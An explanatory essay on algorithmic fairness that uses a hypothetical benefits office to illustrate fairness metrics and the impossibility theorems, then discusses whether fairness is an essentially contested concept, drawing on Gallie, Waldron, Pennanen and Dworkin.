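# Fairness as an essentially contested concept, and how to choose a definition of algorithmic fairness

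## Fairness metrics and why they conflict

Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether computer systems that score or sort people treat them fairly. Banks use such systems to decide who gets a loan, and courts use them to help decide who waits for trial in jail. Most of the literature is recent, but the problem is older. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) recounts how researchers on school and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s proposed several definitions of a fair test and showed that they cannot all hold at once. Computer scientists have since proposed dozens of measures of fairness, and a system that does well on one will often do badly on another.

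Fairness metrics conflict partly because people disagree about what fairness is. That disagreement may be permanent, as with what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called "essentially contested concepts" in 1956. The metrics also conflict for mathematical reasons. This section starts with those because they show which disputes a better system could settle and which would remain.

### What a system can get right and wrong

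These systems guess something an organisation does not know about a person. It may be a future event, such as whether a borrower will repay a loan, or a present fact, such as whether a patient has a disease. Some systems output yes or no, while others produce a numerical risk score that a person or a rule converts into yes or no using a cut-off.

A hypothetical benefits office has too many claims to check by hand, so it uses software to flag files for investigation. It has 1,000 claimants in group A and 1,000 in group B. In A, 200 files contain a serious error; in B, 100 do. The rest are sound. A flag on a faulty file is a true positive, and a flag on a sound file is a false positive. A faulty file that the software doesn't flag is a false negative, and a sound file that it doesn't flag is a true negative. "Positive" means only that the software raised a flag, which here is bad news for the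 claimant. In hiring it would be good news. The chapter *Classification* in the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2023) describes this reversal as a frequent source of confusion.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty files, flagged (true positives) | 160 | 80 |
| Faulty files, missed (false negatives) | 40 | 20 |
| Sound files, flagged (false positives) | 160 | 80 |
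| Sound files, left alone (true negatives) | 640 | 820 |
| All flags | 320 | 160 |

The base rate is the share of a group that has the property the system tries to predict, which is 20% in A and 10% in B. The software finds 80% of the faulty files in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct, so it looks even-handed in those respects. But it sends investigators to 160 of the 800 blameless claimants in A (20%) and 80 of the 900 in B (8.9%), so a blameless claimant in A is more than twice as likely to be investigated as one in B.

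These percentages have different denominators. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of faulty files that the software flags, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share it misses, 1 − TPR. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of blameless claimants whom it flags. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged files that are faulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* incorrectly defines the FPR as wrong flags divided by all flags. That quantity is 1 − PPV, which is 50% for both groups in the benefits office, so using it would hide the disparity in their false positive rates.

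The table also requires knowing the truth about all 2,000 files. A real office learns it only for the files it investigates, so it would have to investigate some unflagged files at random to estimate the rest.

### Five definitions

A fairness metric is a number computed from a system's decisions and people's outcomes to show whether the system treats groups fairly. In the formulas below, Ŷ = 1 means the software flags a file, Y = 1 means the file is faulty, and G is the claimant's group. P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) is the probability that the software flags a file from a claimant in group A.

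Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, holds when the system selects the same share of each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

The benefits office fails demographic parity because it flags 32% of A and 16% of B. The metric doesn't depend on whether the flags are correct, which makes it easy to check and also easy to abuse. Barocas and colleagues imagine a company that hires at the same rate from two groups, but carefully from one and carelessly from the other. The benefits office could similarly choose 240 files in A by careful analysis and 240 in B at random. It would then satisfy demographic parity, but about 216 of the people flagged in B would be blameless.

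Equal error rates means that false positive and false negative rates are the same in each group. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, defined the metric under the name equalised odds:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for y = 0 and for y = 1

When y = 1, the formula requires equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates. When y = 0, it requires equal false positive rates. Software that meets both conditions may still flag more people in A, but only because more files in A are faulty. The office's software meets the condition for faulty files but not for sound ones.

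Predictive parity holds when a flag is equally reliable in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

The office passes this test because 50% of flagged files are faulty in both groups. But the metric doesn't cover files the software doesn't flag, and 5.9% of those are faulty in A (40 of 680) compared with 2.4% in B (20 of 840).

Calibration is a property of a risk score S. A given score must correspond to the same actual frequency of the outcome in every group:

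P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s

Many authors also want that frequency to equal the score, so that 40% of the people who score 40% have faulty files. The difference is slight, since relabelling the scores turns the looser version into the stricter one. Barocas and colleagues add that ordinary machine learning, without any fairness constraint, tends to produce roughly calibrated scores if group membership can be predicted from the data. Requiring calibration may therefore change very little.

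Chouldechova (2017) pointed out in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* that a calibrated score also doesn't guarantee predictive parity once someone applies a cut-off. Suppose the benefits office buys a score with three levels, 80%, 40% and 5%, each accurate in both groups. In A, 130 claimants score 80% and 150 score 40%. In B, 20 score 80% and 100 score 40%. Everyone else scores 5%, and the faulty files still add up to 200 in A and 100 in B. If the office investigates everyone at 40% or above, it is right in 164 of 280 cases in A (59%) and in 56 of 120 in B (47%). It also catches 82% of the faulty files in A but only 56% in B. The decisions fail both predictive parity and equal error rates, even though the score is calibrated and the cut-off is the same for both groups.

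Individual fairness does without groups. It requires that people who are similar in the relevant respects receive similar treatment, and Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, put it as

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

where x and y are two people and d(x, y) is a number for how different they are with regard to the task at hand. M(x) stands for the probabilities with which the system gives x each possible result, and D measures how far apart two such sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision this can be quite simple. If two claimants are 0.1 apart, and one has a 30% chance of an investigation, the other's chance must lie between 20% and 40%.

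This definition depends on d, the measure of how different two people are. Dwork and colleagues expected a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and wanted it to be public and open to revision. They admitted that justifying the assumption that such a measure is available was among the hardest parts of their framework. A system that gives everyone the same chance of investigation satisfies the formula whatever d is, because the formula never requires people to be treated differently. Without an agreed d, we can't apply the formula to the benefits office, so the calculations that follow concern groups.

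### The identity behind the conflict

Let a group have N members and base rate p. Then pN of its files are faulty and (1 − p)N are sound. The software flags TPR × pN of the faulty ones. Those correct flags make up a share PPV of all its flags, so it raises TPR × pN / PPV flags in total, and the wrong ones number (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR × pN. Dividing by the number of blameless people gives the false positive rate, and N cancels:

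FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Chouldechova gives this identity with 1 − FNR in place of TPR. It assumes nothing about how the software works, so it would also hold for a clerk's hunches, as long as some of them were right. The first term, p/(1 − p), is the odds that a file is faulty, which are 0.25 in A and 0.111 in B. With PPV at 50%, the middle term is 1. The false positive rate is therefore 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% in A and 0.111 × 0.8 = 8.9% in B. When PPV and TPR are the same in both groups, the gap in false positive rates comes entirely from the difference in base rates.

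The office can equalize the false positive rates if it gives up either predictive parity or equal true positive rates. It could flag more blameless people in B until the false positive rate there is also 20%, which means flagging 180 of the 900 instead of 80. The software still finds 80 faulty files in B, so only 80 of its 260 flags are correct, or 31%, against 50% in A. Error rates now match, but the office loses predictive parity and investigates another 100 blameless people. Alternatively, it could keep its flags 50% correct in both groups and lower the false positive rate in A to 8.9%. The true positive rate in A then has to fall to about 36%, and the office misses about 129 of the 200 faulty files there.

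Equalising the number of flags also produces unequal errors. The office now raises 480 flags, so each group would receive 240. Even a perfect sorter, which ranks every faulty file above the rest, runs out of faulty files after 200 in A and 100 in B. The remaining flags must fall on at least 40 blameless people in A and 140 in B. These are 5% of the blameless people in A and 15.6% in B, which reverses the earlier disparity. A smaller quota only changes the kind of error. At 100 flags per group, the perfect sorter flags no blameless people, but it leaves half of the faulty files in A unopened and none in B.

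### The impossibility theorems

Two papers showed that examples like these are not coincidences. Both appeared at about the same time, during a public dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

Chouldechova's theorem applies to yes-or-no classifications. If base rates differ between two groups, a classification that satisfies predictive parity cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. This follows directly from the identity, because if PPV and TPR are the same in both groups but p differs, FPR must differ too.

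The obstacle disappears when base rates are equal. For a yes-or-no decision, the other exception is somewhat wider than perfect prediction, the case people usually give. Matsui Smola and Smola show that the theorem also does not apply when a decision produces no false positives or no true positives. If the benefits office acted only on conclusive proof, caught half of the faulty files in each group that way, and never flagged a blameless claimant, its PPV would be 100% and its error rates would be equal across groups, though its predictions would be far from perfect.

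Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, dealt with scores. They set three conditions:

- calibration within each group, in the strict sense that the score equals the frequency;
- balance for the positive class, meaning that people who have the property receive the same average score in each group;
- balance for the negative class, meaning the same for people who lack it.

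The balance conditions extend the idea of equal error rates to scores. The theorem is that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short enough to run on the benefits office. When a score is calibrated, the scores in a group add up to the number of people in it who truly have the property. Call the average score of blameless claimants x and the average score of claimants with faulty files y. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so

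800x + 200y = 200 (group A)

900x + 100y = 100 (group B)

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction, with every blameless claimant scoring zero and every faulty file scoring one. If the base rates were equal, the two equations would be identical and have many solutions. The three-level score described earlier is calibrated but imperfect, so it cannot satisfy balance. Its average for faulty files is 54.5% in A and 31% in B.

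When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it may still fail to. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the conditions are compatible by using a score that gives everyone the same number, which is of no use to an investigator. Their theorem also covers any method of assigning scores, including human judgement, so an office cannot avoid it by returning to caseworkers.

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other metrics when base rates differ. Barocas and colleagues prove that no calibrated score can then have the same distribution in both groups, and that a score satisfying both demographic parity and equal error rates must be unrelated to the outcome. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) uses a graphical method to show that a classifier can satisfy both of those metrics only if the base rates match or the classifier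 is random. The benefits office, for example, still flags 32% of A and 26% of B after the repair that set both false positive rates at 20%. The difference comes entirely from the extra faulty files in A.

### How far "nearly equal" helps

No office needs its metrics to be exactly equal across groups. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version of their theorem, in which a score can nearly meet the three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) measures how much room this leaves in practice by counting the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and PPV that the identity permits when each may differ between groups by a few percentage points. With a five-point margin, many combinations were possible at base-rate gaps of up to 10 points, and in some cases up to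 20. A gap of the same size leaves more room when base rates are near 50%, so base rates of 40% and 50% permit more combinations than the benefits office's 10% and 20%.

Bell and colleagues then used a solver to search five real datasets for a selection of people that met all three requirements within a small margin. It found one for 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group. One of the three failures was a Ukrainian school examination in German, where the base rate was 27% for rural pupils and under 9% for urban ones. The solver was given everyone's true outcome, however, so a system working from ordinary data might not be able to find such a selection even where one exists. They leave open how to build a system that can.

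The identity allows a similar check on the benefits office. Suppose better software is right in 70% of its flags and still finds 80% of the faulty files in each group. The false positive rate falls to 8.6% in A and 3.8% in B, and the gap of 4.8 points fits within a five-point margin. But honest claimants in A are still 2.25 times as likely to be wrongly flagged as those in B. When PPV and TPR are equal across groups, the ratio of the false positive rates equals the ratio of the odds, 0.25 to 0.111, as long as the software makes any false positives. Better prediction therefore reduces the conflict if the gap is measured in points, as in the encouraging results of Bell and colleagues, but not if it is measured as a ratio.

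Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, also measure degrees of unfairness, for risk scores that are calibrated over the whole population. They prove that a weighted sum of the imbalance that Kleinberg and colleagues defined and the miscalibration between groups equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how unevenly the outcome is distributed between the groups. That measure is one group's share of the people who have the property minus its share of those who lack it. In the benefits office, A accounts for 67% of the faulty files and 47% of the sound ones, so the sum is about a fifth of the mean squared error.

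Elzayn and Goldin call this sum an unfairness budget. An adjustment that doesn't change accuracy can only move unfairness from one metric to another, while better prediction reduces the total. On benchmark data, many standard fairness interventions mostly moved unfairness between metrics, and those that reduced accuracy tended to increase the total. Because the terms can be positive or negative, a bias against a group in one term can cancel a bias in its favour in another, so the total can be small even when some people have grounds for complaint.

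Benger and Ligett show in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness* that when the data reveal which group a person belongs to, relaxed versions of calibration and equal error rates trade off along a continuous curve, so a designer can choose a compromise between them. When the data only partly reveal the group, full calibration may be impossible for any system, which counts against the common idea of making software fair by hiding group membership from it.

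Other work changes the problem rather than how closely each condition must be met. Elzayn and Goldin describe a result by Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the score to be calibrated and the decisions based on it to have equal error rates. Neither impossibility theorem rules out that combination, because each applies all its conditions to the same object, either the score or the decisions. The identity still applies to the decisions, so a flag is still less likely to be correct in the group with the lower base rate. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) drops the assumption that people behave the same way whatever the rule. If claimants fill in their forms more carefully because they know how the office picks files, the rule affects the base rates. The paper proves that equal error rates and predictive parity can then both hold. To use the result, an office would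 have to know how its claimants respond to the rule.

Adding more metrics does not help either, according to *The Pokémon Theorem*. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if the groups' data differ in any way, a system that passes any finite list of group comparisons of this kind will fail some other one, even when base rates are equal. This standard is demanding because it treats every statistical difference between the groups as possible unfairness, including differences that nobody would complain about. A limited family of criteria, such as all the linear combinations of a fixed set of features, needs only a limited number of tests, according to the paper. An office that has decided which differences between its claimants matter can test for only those.

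## Gallie's test for an essentially contested concept, applied to fairness

Gallie (1956) introduced the term "essentially contested concept" in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, a paper he read to the Aristotelian Society in London. Pennanen (2021), in a dissertation of the same title, notes that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire had a similar idea of "essentially disputed" concepts at about the same time.

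Two people who disagree about whether a picture is an oil painting can usually settle the question by examining the paint, because they agree on what the words mean. But they may know everything about the picture and still disagree about whether it is a work of art, because they differ over what counts as art. Gallie thought that some disputes like the one about art are genuine even though they never end. Each side has respectable arguments and evidence, so he did not blame confusion or conflicting interests. The dispute over the benefits office's software looks like one of these, since everyone can accept every number in the office's table and still disagree about whether the software is fair.

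### A championship without a scoreboard

Gallie invented a sport to explain how such a dispute could arise. It resembles skittles, and the players only bowl at objects. Each team has its own style. One relies mainly on speed, another on aim, and others on height, swerve or spin, but every style gives each factor some weight because nobody can bowl with speed alone. There are no points or referees. The champions are the team that plays best, and they can lose the title at any time.

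Each team has loyal supporters, while other people drift between teams, swayed by good play or loud applause. At any moment one team has the largest following, and everyone may admit that it is the "effective" champion. Supporters of the other teams still call their own side the true champions. They try to convert people more because they believe their team plays best than because they want a majority. The teams therefore compete both for the title and over what should earn it.

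Gallie set out seven conditions, which he illustrated with this example:

1. The concept is appraisive, meaning that people use it to credit something with value. "The champions" is a term of praise.
2. What it praises is internally complex, although people value it as a whole. Good bowling combines speed, aim and the rest.
3. It is variously describable. People can rank its parts in different orders of importance without contradicting themselves.
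4. It is open to change as circumstances change, in ways that nobody can predict. A team that relies on speed has to adapt to slow alleys and poor light.
5. People use the concept aggressively and defensively. Each party knows that others contest its use and has some appreciation of their criteria.
6. The rival uses derive from an exemplar, an original achievement or tradition whose authority all the parties accept.
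7. It is probable or plausible that competition between the parties sustains or develops the exemplar's achievement as well as possible.

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two, the exemplar and the benefits of competition, to answer an objection that the first five don't rule out. One team may simply be displaying fast bowling and another straight bowling, while they only imagine that they are playing the same game. If so, giving the two activities different names would end the quarrel. But if every team learned by imitating the same earlier team, and all of them accept that team's play as the way to play, each has grounds for saying that it is continuing the same game. Competition then gives them a reason to keep using one word, because the fast bowlers would not have become so good if they had not been trying to win supporters from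 the straight bowlers.

Scientific hypotheses also improve by competing, but scientists have general methods for deciding between them and eventually reject most theories conclusively. Gallie thought that no side in a dispute over an essentially contested concept is ever conclusively defeated.

The objection about confusion has some force when applied to fairness. An engineer might suggest that everyone replace the word "fair" with "demographic parity" or "predictive parity", since each has an exact definition.

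### Merit and co-operation

Gallie tried his conditions on art, democracy, the Christian life and social justice, and admitted that none of these concepts fits them perfectly. Social justice is the closest of the four to fairness. He thought people describe it in only two ways. One is that a society is just if its arrangements give individuals what they merit. The other is that people should co-operate to provide the necessities of a worthwhile life, and distribute what they produce so that everyone who co-operates can have such a life.

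Gallie called the appeal to merit liberal and the appeal to co-operation socialist, but he thought that any morality worthy of the name contains both. In the Gospels' parable of the talents, a master rewards the servants who put his money to good use. In the parable of the vineyard, labourers who worked for an hour receive the same wage as those who worked all day. Parents, too, sometimes encourage their children to show their worth and sometimes to help the family.

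Social justice is unusual in having only two descriptions. Gallie's other examples allow any number, and he saw social justice as a bridge between them and the central concepts of ethics, on which people seem to agree. Fairness is more like art and democracy, which can be described in many ways. For example, a claimant who complains that the benefits office never showed her the evidence against her is complaining of unfairness, though she isn't appealing to merit or co-operation.

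### Fairness and the five defining conditions

Fairness is appraisive, because calling the benefits office fair gives it credit for something. Saying that the software satisfies demographic parity, by contrast, means only that two percentages match, and someone who thinks the match worthless can still agree that it exists. This makes fairness itself, rather than any of the metrics, the candidate for essential contestedness.

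Fairness is also complex. A fair office spares blameless claimants, finds errors equally well in every group, applies its rules consistently and lets people answer an accusation. People value these things together, and would give an office little credit for consistency if it ignored every appeal. Van der Burg (2016), in *Law as a Second-Order Essentially Contested Concept*, discusses Kenneth Ehrenberg's proposal to split complex concepts into parts, some of which may be purely descriptive and leave nothing to contest. Van der Burg replies that, in the case of law, opposing schools disagree about precisely whether the concept can be split without losing something essential. Splitting fairness would also leave a practical problem, because the office would still have to decide which parts to equalise, and its staff would soon be arguing about which choice was fair.

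Fairness is variously describable because people can rank its parts differently without contradicting themselves. One person may care most about protecting blameless claimants and ask for equal false positive rates. Another may care most that a flag is equally reliable for everyone who receives it, and ask for predictive parity. The ranking matters in the benefits office because, as long as the software produces any false positives, the office can satisfy both people only if it catches less than half as large a share of the faulty files in group A as in group B.

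The impossibility theorems do not show that fairness is essentially contested, however. Engineers cannot always make a bridge as light and as strong as they would like, but that does not make the concept of a bridge contested. If base rates were equal, the office could satisfy several metrics at once, and people could still dispute whether that was enough.

Openness is clearest when technology changes what people can do to each other. Van der Burg's example is privacy, which two American lawyers described in 1890 as a right to be left alone and which now means much more. Fairness is open in the same way. Dwork and colleagues allowed for this by keeping their measure of the difference between two people open to revision. A formula such as the one for equal error rates cannot change like this without becoming a different formula.

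Whether "fair" meets Gallie's condition that people use a concept aggressively and defensively depends on how strictly one reads the condition, which he worded in several ways. On a loose reading, people need only appeal to the concept against each other, as they often do in public disputes about risk scores. On a strict reading, each side must also recognise that others contest its use of the concept, and must have some appreciation of their criteria. A programmer who reports equal error rates because a software package calculates them, and has never heard of a rival definition, does not meet the strict version.

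In *Is the Rule of Law an Essentially Contested Concept (in Florida)?* (2002), the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron thinks such awareness is unnecessary. During Florida's 2000 presidential recount, politicians and lawyers on every side invoked the rule of law as though its meaning were obvious. Waldron argues that their quarrel could still deepen people's understanding of the ideal. Van der Burg also drops the requirement, since otherwise a concept could become essentially contested merely because the parties noticed what they were disagreeing about. Fairness passes on the loose reading, which seems the better one.

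### Looking for an exemplar

Gallie's exemplar is an achievement that people try to carry on. The obvious candidate for fairness, "treat like cases alike", is a maxim rather than an achievement, and it suits some definitions better than others. Individual fairness is close to a formula for it, while demographic parity compares the shares selected from two groups without considering whether the people in them are alike. Fairness needs an exemplar that supporters of both definitions could accept.

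Gallie was flexible here in the case of democracy, accepting a long tradition of demands, revolts and reforms directed against inequality. He also noted that many different movements claim the French Revolution as their inspiration. A similar tradition for fairness might consist of the campaigns against excluding people from jobs, schools and loans because of their race or sex. An employer who turned away every Black applicant treated equally qualified people differently, and also kept Black people's share of the jobs at zero. A supporter of "treat like cases alike" can say the employer was wrong to ignore the applicants' qualifications, while a supporter of demographic parity can say the employer was wrong to shut out the group. Both can claim to be continuing the campaigns that ended the practice, much as Gallie's teams all claim descent from the same early players.

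Pennanen reports two objections to exemplars that weaken this case. Ernest Gellner argued that Gallie had the order backwards, because people use an ideal they already hold to decide which events make up a tradition. If one person counts the campaigns for hiring quotas as part of the tradition of fairness and another doesn't, they already disagree about fairness, so the tradition cannot be what unites them. Mark Criley pointed out that a single event can be an exemplar for several concepts. The end of whites-only hiring is a model of fairness, equality and freedom, so two people who admire it may have different concepts in mind.

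Waldron suggests that a shared problem could take the place of the exemplar. The rule of law may have no exemplar, he thinks, but people have been trying for 2,500 years to work out how to make laws rule instead of men. He calls the rule of law a "solution-concept". Fairness can be described the same way. Organisations have to distribute burdens and benefits without knowing everything about the people concerned, and they need to be able to justify how they do it to those who lose. "Treat like cases alike" and demographic parity are both proposed solutions to that problem.

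This is probably the best account of what unites disputes about fairness, but people can address the same problem without sharing a concept. An economist who told the benefits office to investigate whichever files would recover the most money would also be offering a solution, and might justify it to the losers by pointing to the money recovered for the public, without claiming that it was fair. So fairness has no exemplar in Gallie's strict sense. Its loose tradition and common problem make it reasonable to believe that the rivals are arguing about the same thing, but do not prove it.

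### Whether the competition helps

Gallie required that competition plausibly bring the achievement to the best state that circumstances allow. He admitted that this is usually very hard to judge, and that competition may do too much harm even when it meets this requirement, for instance if the supporters in his example neglected their proper business or split into "savage political cleavages".

Supporters of rival metrics have learned a good deal from each other, for instance from the example of a company that satisfies demographic parity by hiring carelessly from one group. But some effort has been wasted, because computer scientists had to rediscover a conflict between definitions that researchers on school and employment tests had found by the 1970s.

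It is less clear that anyone is treated more fairly as a result. With many metrics to choose from, an organisation can advertise whichever one its software passes. The benefits office could truthfully announce that its flags are equally reliable in both groups and never mention the blameless claimants in group A. To find out whether competition had produced the best possible outcome, one would have to compare the present with a world in which everyone had settled on a single definition.

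Van der Burg treats improvement as a potential that depends on circumstances such as open public debate. Gallie's remark that his defence of these concepts is "conditional in the extreme" supports that reading, and fairness meets the condition when it is read that way. As Gallie first wrote the condition, the claim of improvement is plausible for people's understanding of fairness but unproven for their practice. Fairness therefore meets the five defining conditions, but meets the two meant to guard against confusion only in weakened forms.

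### What changes when people recognise the contest

Most people who argue about fairness know that they have opponents. Gallie was interested in those who also recognize that having opponents is part of using the concept at all. He thought they would regard rival uses as having "permanent potential critical value" for their own. For example, a supporter of predictive parity would keep asking about false positive rates, because they show what her preferred metric leaves out. Gallie expected this recognition to improve the quality of argument.

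Gallie also thought that people could change sides for good reasons without a general rule for ranking the sides. He imagined a wavering supporter who watches another team play and suddenly sees how well it continues what the supporter has always admired in the exemplar. The same performance impresses other people without converting them, and Gallie took this as a sign that an argument can have logical force even for people it doesn't persuade.

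Suppose a manager at the benefits office favours predictive parity because she wants to avoid investigating honest people. She then learns that blameless claimants in A are more than twice as likely to be investigated as those in B, and she switches to equal false positive rates. A colleague who cares most about investigators' time finds the figure troubling but does not switch. Both responses are sensible given what each person already valued. Gallie added that a waverer's switch would not be justified if he could withhold his support from every side indefinitely. Usually he cannot, and neither can the office, because it has to choose which files to investigate.

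Recognizing that a concept is essentially contested might also do harm. People who hope to persuade everyone have a reason to keep talking. If they learn that the argument has no end, some may decide to "cut the cackle", as Gallie put it, and get rid of their opponents. He replied that people who reason only when they expect total victory were never very reasonable, and that a bad effect of his thesis would have no logical bearing on whether it is true. This is an adequate defence of the thesis, but it doesn't help someone deciding whether to explain it to a divided committee. In an office, the more likely danger is that a manager who hears that no definition can win will pick the cheapest one.

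### Whether such concepts exist

Many people, including some computer scientists, use "essentially contested" to mean "hotly contested". Waldron searched American law journals and found more than forty concepts with the label, among them bankruptcy, motherhood and discrimination. Almost twenty years later, Waldron (2021) was still objecting to this usage in *The Rule of Law as an Essentially Contested Concept*. He takes "essentially" to mean that the disagreement is about the core of a concept, not just its borderline cases. People who agree about clear cases of blue and green may hesitate over a shade in between, which is a borderline case. Disagreement about democracy goes to the core, because some people regard the United States as a prime example of a democracy while others think it a poor one.

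Fairness has disagreements of both sorts. Whether a gap of four percentage points is small enough to count as equal is a question about edges, which a committee could settle by choosing a number. No cut-off would settle the argument about the benefits office. One person takes the software as a model of fairness because it finds the same share of faulty files in both groups and is right equally often, while another takes it as a model of unfairness because of the blameless claimants. They have some common ground, since hardly anyone would defend investigating people because of their surnames. Ronald Dworkin's distinction between the concept of fairness and people's conceptions of it starts from agreed cases like that one.

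In the most thorough criticism of Gallie, Pennanen concludes that attempts to make a firm case for the existence of essentially contested concepts "have arguably failed". A central problem is disagreement about a concept's core. If the parties agree on the core and argue only about how to apply it, the core is not contested. If they disagree about the core itself, it is hard to say what single concept they share, and they may be talking past each other.

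Pennanen examines several kinds of concept that might escape this dilemma, such as one whose users share criteria but weight them differently. He finds none that guarantees an endless dispute. Neither Gallie's exemplar nor his appeal to competition ensures that the disputants share a concept. His account of changing sides doesn't either, because a person can rationally change her mind during a dispute that rests on a confusion.

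Pennanen's remedy is to look at what people do with a word. They may begin by meaning different things by "fair", but their dispute is essential if each tries to persuade the others to adopt her use as the solution to an important problem they all face. The contested concept is then the whole collection of competing uses, and one can identify it only case by case. If two analysts discover that one meant calibration and the other predictive parity, and agree to use both terms, they had only a misunderstanding. A ministry and a claimants' group may have an essential dispute if each insists that the other accept its idea of a fair investigation.

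The remedy gives up part of what made Gallie's thesis attractive. Gallie seemed to explain why people cannot agree about fairness by the kind of concept it is, but on Pennanen's account nothing in the concept ensures that the dispute will last. Van der Burg tries to keep an explanation like Gallie's. He argues that these concepts refer to ideals, and that every formulation of an ideal leaves out some of its meaning. That is true of the fairness metrics, each of which ignores something people care about. But people could agree to accept an incomplete formulation. The impossibility theorems prove that certain metrics conflict, but no one has proved that people will always disagree about fairness. The reasons to expect it are that they have disagreed so far and that there are many things they can weigh differently.

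### The charge of relativism

Even if no general principle can show which use of "fair" is best, some definitions may still be better supported than others. Gallie argued that universal agreement may be a suitable test of reason in science, but that it fails for politics, religion and art, where people give each other better and worse arguments without ever all agreeing. He was answering an imagined critic who called his paper a "disguised betrayal of reason". The philosopher John Gray, whom Waldron quotes, raised a similar doubt when he asked whether there is a radical fault in the very idea of a contest that nobody can win or lose.

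Van der Burg calls this position pluralism. Two lawyers may each sincerely believe they have the best reading of a constitutional clause, admit that the other has good arguments, and dismiss a third reading as hopeless. Waldron adds that even if democracy is essentially contested, it is false that democracy is a living animal. Some claims about fairness are mistaken in the same way. An office that calculated its false positive rate by dividing wrong flags by all flags would get the wrong figure, whatever its view of fairness.

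Waldron's advice to philosophers who see no point in an argument they cannot win is to "get over it", because they can still hope to improve the debate. He is equally critical of people who use the label "essentially contested" to avoid answering criticism, which he calls "lazy relativism". Anyone who applies the label must show that the contest enriches people's understanding, which a manager does not do by citing Gallie to stop a discussion of error rates.

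These replies refute the idea that any definition of fairness will do, but several reasonable definitions remain. Gallie conceded that people's preferences among these rest partly on differences of attitude that no argument can justify and only psychology or history could explain. Van der Burg uses context to justify some of these preferences. One person, one vote may be the most attractive account of democracy for a state, while accountability and participation may matter more in a workplace. Similarly, the case for equal false positive rates is stronger if an investigation stops someone's benefits for three months than if it means a two-minute phone call.

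## Dworkin on the concept of fairness and conceptions of it

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin agreed with Gallie that reasonable people disagree about fairness, but he thought that some of them were right. His 1972 essay "The Jurisprudence of Richard Nixon", in The New York Review of Books, set out the distinction behind this view, between a concept and conceptions of it. President Nixon had promised to appoint judges who would enforce the law as it stood, and he wanted Congress to stop courts from ordering busing to desegregate schools. The American Constitution guarantees "equal protection of the laws" but has no rule about segregated schools. Many lawyers assumed that such a phrase prohibits only what its framers would have considered a violation. Dworkin thought these lawyers misunderstood how people use words like "equal" and "fair". He illustrated this with the example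 of a parent talking to children.

### The parent's instruction

Dworkin describes a parent who tells the children not to treat others unfairly. The parent has some examples in mind, but the children are supposed to apply the instruction to situations that nobody has thought of yet. The parent may also be wrong about an example. If a child later shows that something the parent considered fair was unfair, the original instruction already covered it. Dworkin said that such a parent wants the family to follow the concept of fairness, not the parent's own conception of it.

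For a group to share the concept, its members must believe that acts can have a special moral defect called unfairness, which consists in wrongly dividing benefits and burdens or wrongly assigning praise or blame. They must also agree on many standard cases and use these as benchmarks for the cases they disagree about. The staff of the benefits office would probably qualify, since they would all call it unfair to investigate people because of their surnames or to punish a claimant for the office's mistake.

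People have different conceptions of fairness when they have different theories of why the standard cases are unfair. One member of staff may object to investigating claimants by surname because a surname is no evidence of an error, so the claimant is burdened for no reason. Another may object because it puts blameless people with that surname at greater risk of investigation than other blameless people. They may never notice that their reasons differ until they look at the office's software, whose flags are equally reliable in both groups but fall more heavily on the blameless claimants in group A. The first person will probably accept the software, and the second will not.

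Dworkin required anyone who defends a conception to connect it with the standard cases. He wrote that a court that declares the death penalty cruel must find a principle that unites it with the thumbscrew and the rack. Similarly, someone who proposes a metric as the best account of fairness should be able to show that the reason for choosing it also explains what is wrong with selecting people for investigation by surname.

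Cases that people agree on can also count against a theory. Suppose claimants with certain surnames make more mistakes because many of them are recent immigrants who struggle with the forms. Software could then use surnames and still raise equally reliable flags for everyone. Most people would probably still call this unfair, which is a problem for the person who objected only that surnames are no evidence. The office could also equalise the risk to blameless claimants by investigating another 100 blameless people in B. Many would deny that this made it any fairer, which is a problem for the other person. Each of them must either change their theory or explain why the common verdict is wrong, and they can make progress this way without first agreeing on a definition.

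### Two instructions to an engineering team

Dworkin distinguished between appealing to the concept of fairness, which poses a moral question, and laying down a conception of fairness, which tries to answer it. A director who tells her engineers to "make it fair" appeals to the concept. If she tells them to "equalise false positive rates" because she thinks fairness requires it, she lays down a conception. Dworkin insisted that these instructions differ in kind, not just in how detailed they are.

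Suppose the engineers equalise the rates by flagging the extra 100 blameless people in B. They have done everything the second instruction required, and if the director dislikes the result, she has to change the instruction. If she had told them to make the system fair, they would have to defend the change as fair, and they might fail.

The director's own opinion also counts for less under the first instruction. She may always have assumed that fairness meant equal false positive rates, but if an engineer convinces her that another metric is fairer, he has followed her instruction better than she would have. Under the second instruction, an engineer who substitutes a better metric has disobeyed her.

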